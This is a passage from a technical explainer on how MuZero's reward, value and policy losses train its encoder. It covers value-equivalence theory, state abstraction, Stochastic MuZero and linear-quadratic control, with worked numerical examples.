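The policy target can train the encoder to keep facts that barely affect the value. For example, a long corridor might contain a coin worth 10 points, ten squares away either to the left or to the right. MuZero's discount in Atari is 0.997, so a first step in the wrong direction, which delays the coin by two time steps, lowers the value by only about 0.06 points. A network that didn't encode the coin's side and predicted the average of the two values would be off by 0.03, a squared error of 0.0009. A VPN's training would do little to make it encode the coin's side until the coin came within range of its reward predictions.

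The search compares the two steps directly, and its rescaling of values can magnify the difference. If the tree contains no larger gap, a difference of 0.06 points is rescaled to 1, and the better step gets most of the visits. If it gets 90% of them, a prior of 50% for each step has a cross-entropy of 0.69, against a minimum of 0.33, and the encoder receives a strong correction. However, the search can only magnify a difference that the predicted rewards and values already contain. If the latent state contains no information about the coin's side, the search can't distinguish the two steps either.

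The policy target is also less noisy than the value target in board games. A good position in Go can have a value target of −1 because the player blundered a hundred moves later, but the policy target is based on visit counts, which depend only on the search from that position. It provides 362 numbers per position instead of one. However, any errors in the model used for the search also affect the visit counts.

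Two experiments suggest that these targets matter. Schrittwieser and colleagues retrained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning and no search, and its final score was much lower. They suspect the search provides a stronger learning signal. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's planning was most useful for computing learning targets and generating data.

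### The joint loss

To train the networks, MuZero picks a position from a stored game, encodes its history and unrolls the dynamics function for K = 5 steps with the actions that the agent really took. The loss adds up the errors of all predictions along the way:

$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[l^r(u_{t+k},r^k_t)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k_t)+l^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k_t)\right]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms in the bracket compare the predicted reward, value and policy with their targets. The last term penalises large weights. It shrinks all weights alike, so at most it weakens features that no prediction uses.

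The sum starts at k = 0, whereas the VPN's sum started after the first transition. MuZero therefore trains the value and the policy prior on the encoder's direct output as well as on five unrolled latent states. Rewards come from the dynamics function, so in practice the reward errors start at k = 1. In an Atari game with 18 actions, one training position provides 6 values, 5 rewards and 6 × 18 probabilities, for a total of 119 target numbers. In board games, which have no rewards before the end, MuZero omits the reward term.

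MuZero's loss has no term that compares a latent state with an observation or with another latent state. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent states are "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to the predictions. The latent state encoded directly from a position and the one reached by unrolling the model from an earlier position are related only through training to predict the same targets, including those for later steps.

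### Following the gradient into the encoder

A simple example, in which each latent state is a single number, shows how these errors combine. Let the encoder multiply the observation by a weight, s⁰ = w·o, with w = 0.5 and o = 2. Let the dynamics function be s¹ = 0.8·s⁰ + 0.4, and let the predicted value be the latent state itself. The value targets are 1.5 now and 1.0 one step later.

The encoder outputs s⁰ = 1, which is 0.5 too low, and the dynamics function outputs s¹ = 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. With squared errors, the gradients on the encoder's weight are

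$$\frac{\partial (s^0-1.5)^2}{\partial w}=2(1-1.5)\times 2=-2$$

$$\frac{\partial (s^1-1.0)^2}{\partial w}=2(1.2-1.0)\times 0.8\times 2=0.64$$

MuZero halves the gradient as it passes back through the dynamics function, so the gradient from the error one step ahead becomes 0.32 and the total is −1.68. Training moves the weight against the gradient, so w still goes up, but by less than it would without that error.

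Training can resolve this conflict, because the same error also lowers the dynamics function's factor of 0.8 and constant of 0.4. If w rises to 0.75 and the constant falls to −0.2, then s⁰ = 1.5 and s¹ = 1.0, and both predictions are exact. With the same w, they are also exact if the constant stays at 0.4 and the factor falls to 0.4, so the targets for this one sequence don't determine which dynamics function the agent learns.

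Halving has a larger effect over several steps. The gradient from an error five steps ahead passes back through five applications of the dynamics function, and MuZero halves it each time, which leaves 1/32 of it. If all six latent states receive errors of equal size and the dynamics function itself passes gradients back unchanged, halving reduces the unrolled states' share of the encoder's training signal from five sixths to a little under half. The encoder's own output contributes 1 unit, and the five unrolled states contribute 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 0.97 units. The real proportions depend on the sizes of the errors and on the network, but halving always shifts the encoder's training towards the present and the near future.

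Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced the halving for a different reason, to keep the total gradient on the dynamics function constant. They also multiply the losses by 1/K, where K is the number of unrolled steps, so that the overall gradient doesn't grow with K. In the example K is 1, so this factor has no effect.

### Keeping the numbers in range

A dynamics function that enlarges its input slightly at each step could produce huge numbers deep in the search tree. MuZero prevents this by rescaling each latent state so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1, the same range as the action input:

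$$s_{\text{scaled}}=\frac{s-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}$$

The latent states (−2, 0, 6) and (−4, 0, 12) both become (0, 0.25, 1). The encoder therefore has to express a high value through the sizes of the entries relative to each other, rather than by making them all larger as the one-number encoder above did.

Rewards and values in Atari need separate treatment, since one game may pay 1 point for a success and another 10,000. MuZero first compresses each target with the function

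$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1+0.001x\right)$$

The function h, which is unrelated to the encoder, compresses the targets, turning 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into about 109. The network then outputs probabilities for the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7 becomes a probability of 0.3 for the number 3 and 0.7 for the number 4, and the loss is a cross-entropy. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this more stable than squared error, whose gradient grows with the size of the mistake, so that a single large reward could dominate an update of the encoder. The cross-entropy gradient on each of the 601 raw scores that produce the probabilities stays between −1 and 1.

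### Rules that the networks have to learn

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to find the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero has to get all of this from its latent states, except the legal moves at the root, where it can query the environment to exclude illegal ones.

Deeper in the tree, the search could try to play a Go stone on an occupied point. It rarely does, because illegal moves never receive visits at the root, so their policy targets are zero. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. To do this for unrolled latent states, the prediction function needs information in the latent state about which points are occupied. Training on these policy targets therefore encourages the encoder to represent parts of the rules that it would learn only slowly from the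 final result alone.

MuZero's search does not treat the end of a game specially, so a simulation can continue past it. In training, MuZero treats the final position as an absorbing state, so every action leads back to it. For example, if the agent ends the game by picking up the large coin on the first of five unrolled steps, the reward and value targets for the remaining four steps are zero. The dynamics function therefore has to learn to keep the information that the game is over, whichever actions follow.

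### Reanalyze

The targets in a stored game come from the networks that played it, which may be much weaker than the current ones. MuZero Reanalyze, a second version in the 2019 paper, searches old positions again with the latest weights. It uses the new visit counts as policy targets in 80% of training updates. It also bootstraps the value targets from more recent weights. The observations, actions and rewards stay the same, so Reanalyze can improve the agent's evaluation of an old position but can't show what would have happened after a different move.

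Better targets make it worthwhile to use the same data more often. Reanalyze draws an average of 2 training samples per position, compared with 0.1 in the standard version, which never trains on most positions as starting points. To avoid overfitting the value function, Schrittwieser and colleagues also reduced the weight of the value loss to a quarter and used five observed rewards per value target instead of ten. The shorter sum also includes fewer moves by the old policy. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues later developed the method in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), where an agent can also learn from a fixed set of recorded play without new games.

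### The results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although it used 16 residual blocks for each position in the search tree instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the latent states may store earlier computation. AlphaZero evaluated each position from scratch, whereas a MuZero latent state five moves deep has passed through the encoder once and the dynamics function five times. Each pass uses 16 blocks, for 96 in total. If this explanation is right, an unrolled latent state can contain analysis of the position as well as the position itself.

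The table shows results on 57 Atari games. A score of 0% corresponds to random play and 100% to a human tester. The strongest earlier agents were R2D2 with large amounts of data and LASER with small amounts, and both are model-free.

| Agent | Frames of play | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
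| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games with about half as many frames. The median score improved only modestly, and the agents differ in so many ways that the scores don't show whether MuZero's encoder was better. The gap is wider at 200 million frames, where Reanalyze also trains more on each frame.

MuZero learned almost nothing in a few games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 and R2D2 scored 2,061. In Venture it scored 0.4, while R2D2 scored 1,971. Both games rarely give rewards. The likely first cause is poor exploration, which also affects the encoder. If the agent never finds a reward, all the reward targets are zero, and the values and the search have no basis for distinguishing one position from another.

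### Later changes to the search

A search with few simulations can produce a policy target that is worse than the prior it started from. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the prior gives an average value of 0.2. If the search has two simulations and uses them on the two most probable actions, it misses the third, and its choice is worth 0.

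Gumbel MuZero adds random noise to the prior's raw scores and searches the actions that then score highest, so every action has a chance of being searched. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to drawing actions from the prior without repeats. The search then repeatedly discards the worse half of the candidates. The policy target uses the estimated values instead of visit counts. An action with a value above the prior's average gains probability, one below it loses probability, and an unvisited action counts as average. If the two simulations in the example try the first and third actions, visit counts would give a target of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which rules out the second action only because the search didn't try it. The new target keeps the second action possible and moves probability from the first action to the third.

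Gumbel MuZero provably never makes the policy worse when its value estimates are correct. In 9 × 9 Go, the original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned with two. With many simulations, the two performed about equally well. Gumbel MuZero keeps the same encoder architecture but can train it on usable policy targets from far fewer simulations.

In robot control, a joint can take infinitely many positions, so a search can't list them all. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues had MuZero search a small random sample of actions. Such agents usually describe their policy as a bell curve and fit it to the best action in the sample. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that, under simple assumptions, this tends to widen the curve, because the best of several samples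 usually lies further from the centre than a typical one. The paper instead divides each joint's range into 31 steps, which avoids the problem but introduces a small rounding error.

Other variants change the latent state or the dynamics function. COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), replaces the single grid of numbers with a set of slots, one for each object. *TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025) replaces step-by-step unrolling with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer computes all the later latent states at once from the encoded latent state and a whole sequence of actions. This shortens the gradient's path, because every predicted latent state connects directly to the encoder's output and an error five steps ahead doesn't need to pass through four intermediate states.

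TransZero also avoids visit counts, which would force the search to expand the tree one node at a time. Instead, it weighs actions by their estimated value and the uncertainty of that estimate. On Lunar Lander, a simple landing game, TransZero trained in about an eleventh of MuZero's time and reached the same final reward. In a small grid world, it was 2.5 times as fast. Malmsten and Böhmer haven't yet shown the same gain on harder tasks.

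### MuZero's successors in 2025 and 2026

Agents descended from MuZero are among the strongest in simulated robot control. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) introduces EZ-M, a single agent trained on many humanoid tasks at once. It combines Gumbel search with Reanalyze and adds a consistency loss on the latent states. All tasks share the same encoder and dynamics function because the laws of physics are the same whether the robot is walking or reaching. EZ-M achieved the best results on HumanoidBench, a set of whole-body control tasks, within a million steps of experience.

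*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* built on EZ-M and improved on it later the same year. The score rose from 406 to 613 in a test where a simulated dog has to run. On the hard HumanoidBench tasks, the new agent reached a normalised score of 0.743 with 16 million parameters, while BRC, an agent without a planning model, scored 0.576 with about a billion. The new agent still trailed the best rival at crawling, sitting and balancing. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) took the approach beyond games and robots by applying Gumbel search with a learned model to exact combinatorial optimisation.

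On Atari, other methods have matched or passed MuZero. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched its score with an agent that trains a model through an additional loss but chooses its moves without deep search. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a computer search over many environments to find the learning rule. Oh and Farquhar had earlier led the work on the VPN and TreeQN. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule outperformed earlier hand-designed ones on Atari, averaging 13.86 times the human score over the middle half of the results. The rule also determines what the agent's network learns to predict. Some of these predictions anticipate large rewards, and others anticipate how evenly the agent's policy will soon spread probability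 across actions.

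## What must the encoder keep, and what may it throw away?

An encoder discards information whenever it gives two different situations the same latent state. Whether this does any harm depends on what the agent has to predict afterwards.

Take two states, A and B, from which any action ends the game. Going right pays 1 point in both, while going left pays 0 in A and −1 in B. For an agent that always goes right, an encoder that merges A and B loses nothing, because a prediction of 1 is correct for both. For left, the merged latent state can give only one number. If half of the recorded steps to the left start in A and half in B, a prediction p has an expected squared error of

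$$\tfrac12\,p^2+\tfrac12\,(p+1)^2$$

which is lowest at p = −0.5, where an error of 0.25 remains. If the agent never tries left, no training error depends on p, and the network may predict anything. Rare actions train the encoder only weakly. If the agent goes left in 5% of its steps, separating A from B lowers the average squared error by just 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125.

A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. With predictions of −0.5 for left and 1 for right, a planner still goes right in both states, which is the best policy. But if the reward for right were −0.7, the best action would be left in A and right in B. A planner using the merged state would choose left in both and lose 0.3 points in B. Untried actions are riskier. If the agent has never tried left and the network happens to predict 3 for it, a search will select it. An agent that is still playing will then try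 left and correct the mistake, but one that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't. Trained MuZero models also become less accurate for unfamiliar policies.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this dependence on policies into a definition. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes any guess v at the values of all states and updates it by looking one step ahead under a policy π:

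$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\right]$$

In the corridor with two coins, if we start by guessing a value of 0 everywhere, three updates for the policy of always going right give that policy's true values, and further updates don't change them.

A learned model has an operator of its own, which uses predicted rewards and next states instead of real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

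$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

In the earlier maze example, the goal moves with equal probability to a cell near the agent (worth 8) or one far away (worth 2). A model that always predicts a third position worth 5 gives the same update as the environment, because the two cells average 5. If 𝒱 also includes a function that is 1 when the goal is near and 0 otherwise, the environment's average for that function is 0.5. The function is either 0 or 1 at the third position, so the model no longer matches the environment.

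Adding policies or functions can therefore only shrink the class of equivalent models. The true model always belongs to it, and if the sets contain every policy and every function, nothing else does. Grimm and colleagues also bounded how fast the class shrinks. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the transition probabilities keep at most

$$|S|\,\bigl(|S||A|-mk\bigr)$$

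free dimensions. Five states and two actions give ten probability distributions with four free numbers each, or 40 in total. Two policies that choose different actions everywhere leave at most 30 free dimensions with two functions, 20 with three and none with five. A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set has no effect.

This freedom is useful when the model is too small to describe everything. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training fits the observed transitions as closely as possible. This spreads the model's limited capacity over all policies and functions, so training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. Grimm and colleagues tested this in two small grid games, Four Rooms and Catch, by restricting the rank of the model's transition matrices. Models trained with a value-equivalence loss led to better policies than maximum-likelihood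 models, especially under the tightest restrictions. The data came from a random policy, so this test doesn't involve the problem of untried actions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a model a "task-relevant misspecification", since it can give correct values while getting observations wrong. Exact equality is still a strict requirement, and *Deciding What to Model* (2022) uses an approximate version.

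Grimm and colleagues interpret both the Value Prediction Network (VPN) and MuZero as methods that seek value equivalence for sequences of actions from the agent's own policy. The VPN matches only its value function, while MuZero matches many functions, because each of its value bins and each component of its policy counts as a separate function. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this may explain MuZero's stronger performance, but they didn't test it.

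### From arbitrary functions to value functions

If 𝒱 contains every function, it also contains the function that is 1 when the torch on the corridor wall is lit and 0 otherwise. The model then has to predict the torch, although no reward depends on it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid this by comparing the results of k updates in a row:

$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi,\mathcal{V})=\{\tilde m:\ \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v=\mathcal{T}_\pi^k v\ \text{ for all }\pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal{V}\}$$

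Suppose the torch switches between lit and unlit at every step, but in the model it never changes. Consider only policies that ignore the torch. After one step the model is wrong about the torch, but after two steps the real torch is back in its original state and the model is right. The model therefore belongs to the classes of order 2, 4 and 6, but not to those of order 1 or 3. In general, as long as updates never lead out of 𝒱, the order-k class lies inside the order-K class whenever K is a multiple of k.

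As k grows, the starting function matters less, because each update multiplies it by γ. With γ = 0.9, its weight after 50 steps is about 0.005. In the limit, only rewards count, and the result is the policy's value function. This allows a definition of equivalence that doesn't depend on a choice of functions. A model is *proper* value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives every policy in the set its true value in every state.

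If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This is because the model assigns every deterministic policy its true value, and at least one deterministic policy is optimal. Leaving out a single policy removes the guarantee, since that policy might be the only optimal one. The corridor has eight deterministic policies (two actions on each of three squares), but the number grows exponentially with the number of states.

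Such a model can still differ greatly from the environment. In Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues found one with many diagonal moves that the environment forbids. The errors cancelled out, so every policy had the same value in the model as in the environment.

However, "all deterministic policies" includes the policy of going right when the torch is lit and left when it isn't. In the real environment, an agent that follows this policy from square 2 with the torch lit steps back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever and earns nothing. In the model with the unchanging torch, the agent walks straight to the large coin, and the policy's value is 8.1. The model is therefore wrong for this policy, although it is right for every policy that ignores the torch. An encoder that drops the torch removes the problem, because the agent computes its policy from the latent state and can no longer react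 to the torch. What the encoder discards therefore also limits which policies the model has to evaluate correctly.

### What a low MuZero loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues showed that a simplified version of MuZero's loss bounds the error in proper value equivalence from above. They replace the cross-entropies with squared errors and leave out the policy loss. They also assume that the search returns the same value as the value network, and that the training states follow the long-run distribution of the behaviour policy π. Finally, they assume that errors in the value network are smooth, meaning that the largest error is less than g times the root-mean-square error. Then, for some constant C,

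$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{MuZero}}\right]\ \ge\ \left\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\right\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side applies K updates with the model to the true value function. If these leave the function unchanged, the model is proper value equivalent for π.

An average squared error is at least the square of the average error, so the loss limits the errors in the expected rewards and values. The value error on encoded latent states also limits how far the value network is from the true values, because using n real rewards and a bootstrap multiplies that distance by at most γⁿ. The proof then uses the triangle inequality to add up the errors of the value network, the predicted rewards and the K-step value prediction.

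The constant can be large. In the derivation, C = a(a + K + 2), where

$$a=\frac{\gamma^K(g+\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma^n}$$

MuZero's Atari settings are γ = 0.997, n = 10 and K = 5. The largest error is never smaller than the root-mean-square error, so g is at least 1 and C is at least about 4,760. A loss of 0.01 then guarantees at best that the error on the right-hand side is below about 6.9. Training may produce a far better model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In a random environment, the loss also stays above zero even if every expected value is correct, because individual outcomes vary.

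The theorem also covers only one policy, but guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. If the behaviour policy always goes right in states A and B, the loss can be zero whatever the model predicts for left. MuZero's actual loss is somewhat stricter than the theorem for a policy that varies its actions, because it applies to each recorded sequence of actions, not just to their average.

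Grimm and colleagues used this gap to modify MuZero. They stored past policies with their value functions and added a value loss for each, corrected for the difference between the stored policy and the one that collected the data. This slightly improved the median score on 57 Atari games with 500 million frames of play. They note that training on stored games from older policies may bring some of the same benefit.

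### Older rules for merging states

In both papers, Grimm and colleagues take the state as given and study which models of it are good enough. Research on state abstraction is instead about which states an agent may merge. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe abstraction as treating groups of states as indistinguishable by ignoring irrelevant information.

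The Q\*-irrelevance rule merges two states only if every action has the same optimal Q-value in both. A and B have the same best action and the same value, but the rule keeps them apart because the Q-value for left is 0 in one and −1 in the other. DQN would therefore have to separate A and B to predict all its Q-values correctly.

Bisimulation is stricter than Q\*-irrelevance. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) explains, it merges states only if they have the same rewards and the same transitions to each merged group. Suppose state C gives 9 points immediately and ends the game, while state D gives nothing now and 10 points one step later. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 9, so Q\*-irrelevance allows merging them, but bisimulation does not because their immediate rewards differ.

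The table shows which mergers each rule permits. In the last column, the two states differ only in whether the torch is lit, and the torch switches on or off at every step.

| Rule | A and B | C and D | Torch lit and unlit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best action | yes | yes | yes |
| Same optimal Q-values | no | yes | yes |
| Bisimulation | no | no | yes |
| Same rewards and same future observations | no | no | no |

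Ni and colleagues proved that an encoder that satisfies bisimulation also satisfies Q\*-irrelevance, but the reverse is not always true. Their result holds for histories of observations as well as for single states. They list the abstraction that MuZero learns as "unknown". A perfectly trained MuZero encoder would support correct Q-values and rewards, but no part of the loss requires its latent state to predict the next encoded state. That is the condition missing for bisimulation, since they also proved that correct Q-values and latent prediction together imply correct reward prediction.

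Predicting rewards over many steps can supply much of what is missing. Suppose two states in a deterministic environment yield the same rewards for every sequence of actions. If the agent takes the same action in both, the next two states must also yield the same rewards for every sequence of actions. Merging states with identical reward sequences therefore satisfies bisimulation.

MuZero's training covers less than this, because it uses only recorded sequences and predicts individual rewards for only five steps. Later rewards enter only as part of a discounted sum. The loss therefore makes MuZero separate C from D, but it would let MuZero merge them if one led to a reward of 9 points in seven steps and the other to 10 in eight. The environment affects how much of the state such predictions determine, and in some linear systems predicting costs is enough to recover the state.

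### Rewards alone, with distracting pendulums

In *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction*, Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder and a dynamics function only to predict rewards several steps ahead, with no loss on values, policies, observations or latent states. To act, the agent sampled 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, refined them towards the 100 with the highest predicted reward, took one action and planned again.

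They justify this design with a guarantee. If the mean squared error of the discounted rewards over H steps is at most ε² for every action sequence, the plan with the highest predicted return falls short of the best H-step plan by at most 2εH. The paper prints √H instead of H because of an error in the proof, which treats a sum of absolute errors as the square root of a sum of squares. If all 12 predicted rewards are 0.1 too high, the total is 1.2 too high, but the printed formula would allow only 0.35. With either bound, the condition has to hold for every sequence the planner might consider, and a low error on recorded sequences doesn't establish that.

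The main test used the standard task of swinging up a pendulum and balancing it. The agent observed up to 15 pendulums, each described by three numbers, but it controlled only one, and its rewards depended only on that one. Random actions drove the others. The latent state had three numbers however many pendulums the agent observed.

Havens and colleagues compared their model with one that learned its latent state by predicting the full observation, and with DeepMDP, which predicts one reward and the next latent state. All three models learned from 20,000 steps of recorded play, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free agent, received a million steps. The table gives the average return, where values closer to zero are better.

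| Pendulums | Reward prediction | Observation prediction | DeepMDP | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −138 | −138 | −374 | −145 |
| 2 | −164 | −452 | −373 | −150 |
| 5 | −166 | −858 | −665 | −152 |
| 10 | −156 | −913 | −540 | −151 |
| 15 | −185 | −922 | −579 | −158 |

With one pendulum, predicting observations worked as well as predicting rewards. Observation prediction failed when a second, irrelevant pendulum was added, because a state of three numbers can't describe two pendulums and the loss gave both equal weight. The reward model kept most of its performance even with 14 distractors. SAC was even less affected, which suggests that training without observation targets, rather than using a model, protects the encoder from distractors. The reward model did, however, need only a fiftieth as much data as SAC.

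A harder test used simulated running cheetahs, each described by 17 numbers. After 500 episodes, the reward model scored 503 with one cheetah and 501 with four irrelevant ones added. SAC took about 3,000 episodes to reach that level with one cheetah, and it did worse with five.

These results show that reward prediction can focus a very small latent state on the relevant part of the observation. They don't show that an encoder with spare capacity would discard the rest, because a latent state of three numbers had no room for it. The pendulum task also gives an informative reward at every step. Havens and colleagues list sparse rewards and random dynamics as open problems for their method.

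### How a value loss treats random predictions

Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues developed from 2017 on, turns the aim of value equivalence into a loss. One version compares the average value of the model's predicted next states with the average value of the real ones. But the agent sees only one real next state at a time. If the model is stochastic, training usually also draws one prediction from it and squares the difference between the two values.

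Voelcker and colleagues showed in 2025 that this shortcut changes what the loss rewards. Let x̂ be a state drawn from the model and x the real next state. Since the two draws are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V(\hat x)-V(x))^2\right]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat x)]-\mathbb{E}[V(x)]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,V(\hat x)+\mathrm{Var}\,V(x)$$

The first term on the right is the error that training should reduce. The last term depends only on the environment. The middle term penalises the model for the spread of its predictions, even if that spread is correct.

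For the randomly moving goal, a perfect model gets the average value right, but its loss is 18: 9 from its own spread and 9 from the environment's. Suppose a third position is worth 4, and another model always predicts that position. Its loss is 10: 1 from the wrong average, 0 from its own spread and 9 from the environment's. The loss is therefore lower for a model that is wrong about both the outcomes and their average value.

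This bias is easy to correct because a program can draw any number of samples from its own model. Averaging k predictions before taking the difference divides the penalty by k, and Voelcker and colleagues subtract an estimate of what remains. They tested the correction on small random decision problems, where it reliably gave the lowest error in the predicted values except when the environment was nearly deterministic.

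MuZero's loss causes another problem with stochastic models, because it also trains the value function. Suppose the model is perfect and draws the near position. The real goal has moved near in only half of these cases, so the value target is 8 half the time and 2 the other half, and the best prediction is 5. The same happens for the far position, so both values move towards 5 and the value errors no longer train the encoder to distinguish the two positions. Subtracting the variance doesn't solve this, since it guarantees only the correct average over positions. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function separately, for example on latent states encoded from real observations. In simulated humanoid control, the variance correction still clearly improved the MuZero-style loss, but it made less difference on the dog tasks.

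The original MuZero avoids both biases because its dynamics function is deterministic, so its predictions have no spread.

### Stochastic MuZero

A deterministic model has a different weakness when the agent must react to a random event. Suppose a coin lands after the agent's first action. The agent sees which side is up, then wins 1 point for naming that side and loses 1 for naming the other, so it can always win. But a deterministic model has only one latent state for the moment after the toss, so a search can't choose a different answer for each side. If the recorded answers were random, the model predicts an average reward of 0 for both answers.

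*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by learning discrete codes for the possible effects of an action and searching over the codes as well as the actions. In chess, with the opponent treated as part of the environment, the resulting agent beat a version of MuZero trained on recorded games. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) then introduced Stochastic MuZero, which builds a similar idea into MuZero.

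Schrittwieser's 2022 post on *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* explains that Stochastic MuZero splits each step of the model in two. A deterministic function takes the latent state and the action and returns an *afterstate*, the situation after the action but before the random event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. The model then predicts a probability for each possible outcome, and a second function turns the afterstate and one outcome into the next latent state. The search chooses an action at each latent state with MuZero's usual formula, and draws an outcome at each afterstate according to the predicted probabilities. In the coin game, each side of the coin gets its own branch, and the search finds the winning answer in both.

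The agent isn't given the possible outcomes, so during training an additional network reads the observation that came next and assigns it one of a fixed number of codes. The dynamics function receives this code, and a new loss trains the model to predict the code from the afterstate. The loss has no term for reconstructing the observation, so a code needs to capture only what helps the other predictions.

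This also requires the encoder to keep the information needed to predict the probabilities of random events. In the puzzle game 2048, for example, a new tile appears in a random empty cell after each move, so the latent state needs to contain information about which cells are empty.

The codes also reduce the mismatch that Voelcker and colleagues found. If the goal moved near, the model unrolls with the code for "near", and the value target comes from the same outcome. This works only as far as the code captures what happened. Voelcker and colleagues point out that Stochastic MuZero left the value loss unchanged and that its discrete codes rely on a biased gradient estimate.

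Stochastic MuZero matched the original MuZero in Go and strongly outperformed it in 2048, where it also beat earlier agents that had access to the game's simulator. In backgammon, with a much smaller search, it outperformed GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong conventional program that examines several million positions per move on average. The model learned to use 21 chance outcomes in backgammon, exactly the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one in Go, which has no randomness.

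## Can reward and value prediction alone recover the true state?

In some linear systems, reward and value prediction alone can recover the true state, up to a choice of coordinates. Tian and colleagues proved this in two papers, from 2022 and 2026, the second of which includes a simplified version of MuZero. The result goes beyond value equivalence, which only requires a model to give correct values, because an encoder trained on costs recovers the best available estimate of the state itself.

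Both papers study linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard problem in control theory. The problem has an exact solution when the system is known, so researchers can compare the learned encoder with the correct one.

### A room, a radiator and a noisy thermometer

Suppose a controller has to keep a room at a set temperature. The state x consists of two numbers, the deviations of the room and of the radiator from their set temperatures. At each time step, the room's deviation becomes the average of the two numbers. The radiator keeps half of its own deviation and gains whatever heat the controller adds. The controller sees only a noisy thermometer in the room. LQG control covers all systems of the form

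$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+v_t$$

where u is the input (the action), y is the observation, and w and v are random noise from a Gaussian distribution. The cost at each step is quadratic in the state and the input:

$$c_t=x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$$

For the room, this could be the squared deviation of the room temperature plus the squared input. The cost does not directly include the radiator's temperature.

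Because of the noise, no encoder can recover x exactly. The best estimate comes from the Kalman filter, which first predicts the next state from its current estimate z and then corrects the prediction with the new observation:

$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bu_t+L\bigl(y_{t+1}-C(Az_t+Bu_t)\bigr)$$

If the filter predicts a room deviation of 2 degrees, the thermometer reads 3 and the room's entry in the gain matrix L is 0.2, the new estimate is 2.2. The same 1-degree difference between reading and prediction also raises the estimate for the radiator, which no sensor measures. Noisier sensors lead to a smaller gain. The best controller then multiplies the estimate by a fixed matrix, u = Kz.

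In MuZero's terms, the Kalman filter is the ideal encoder. Applying its formula repeatedly expresses z as a weighted sum of past observations and inputs, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. A single matrix M, applied to the last H steps of history, is therefore almost as good as the filter. Tian and colleagues' method must find M without being given A, B, C or Q, and without predicting observations.

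### From costs to an encoder

The cost at a single step may not depend on the whole state. If the room is 2 degrees too warm, the current cost is 4 whether the radiator's deviation is 0 or 6. Without noise or input, the room's deviation one step later is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the two-step total costs are 5 and 20. Tian and colleagues therefore use the sum of the costs over several steps as their target, much as MuZero predicts values as well as single rewards. The 2026 paper sums the costs over as many steps as the state has dimensions and subtracts the known cost of the inputs.

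With suitably chosen coordinates, this total is the squared length of the state estimate, plus a constant b and some noise:

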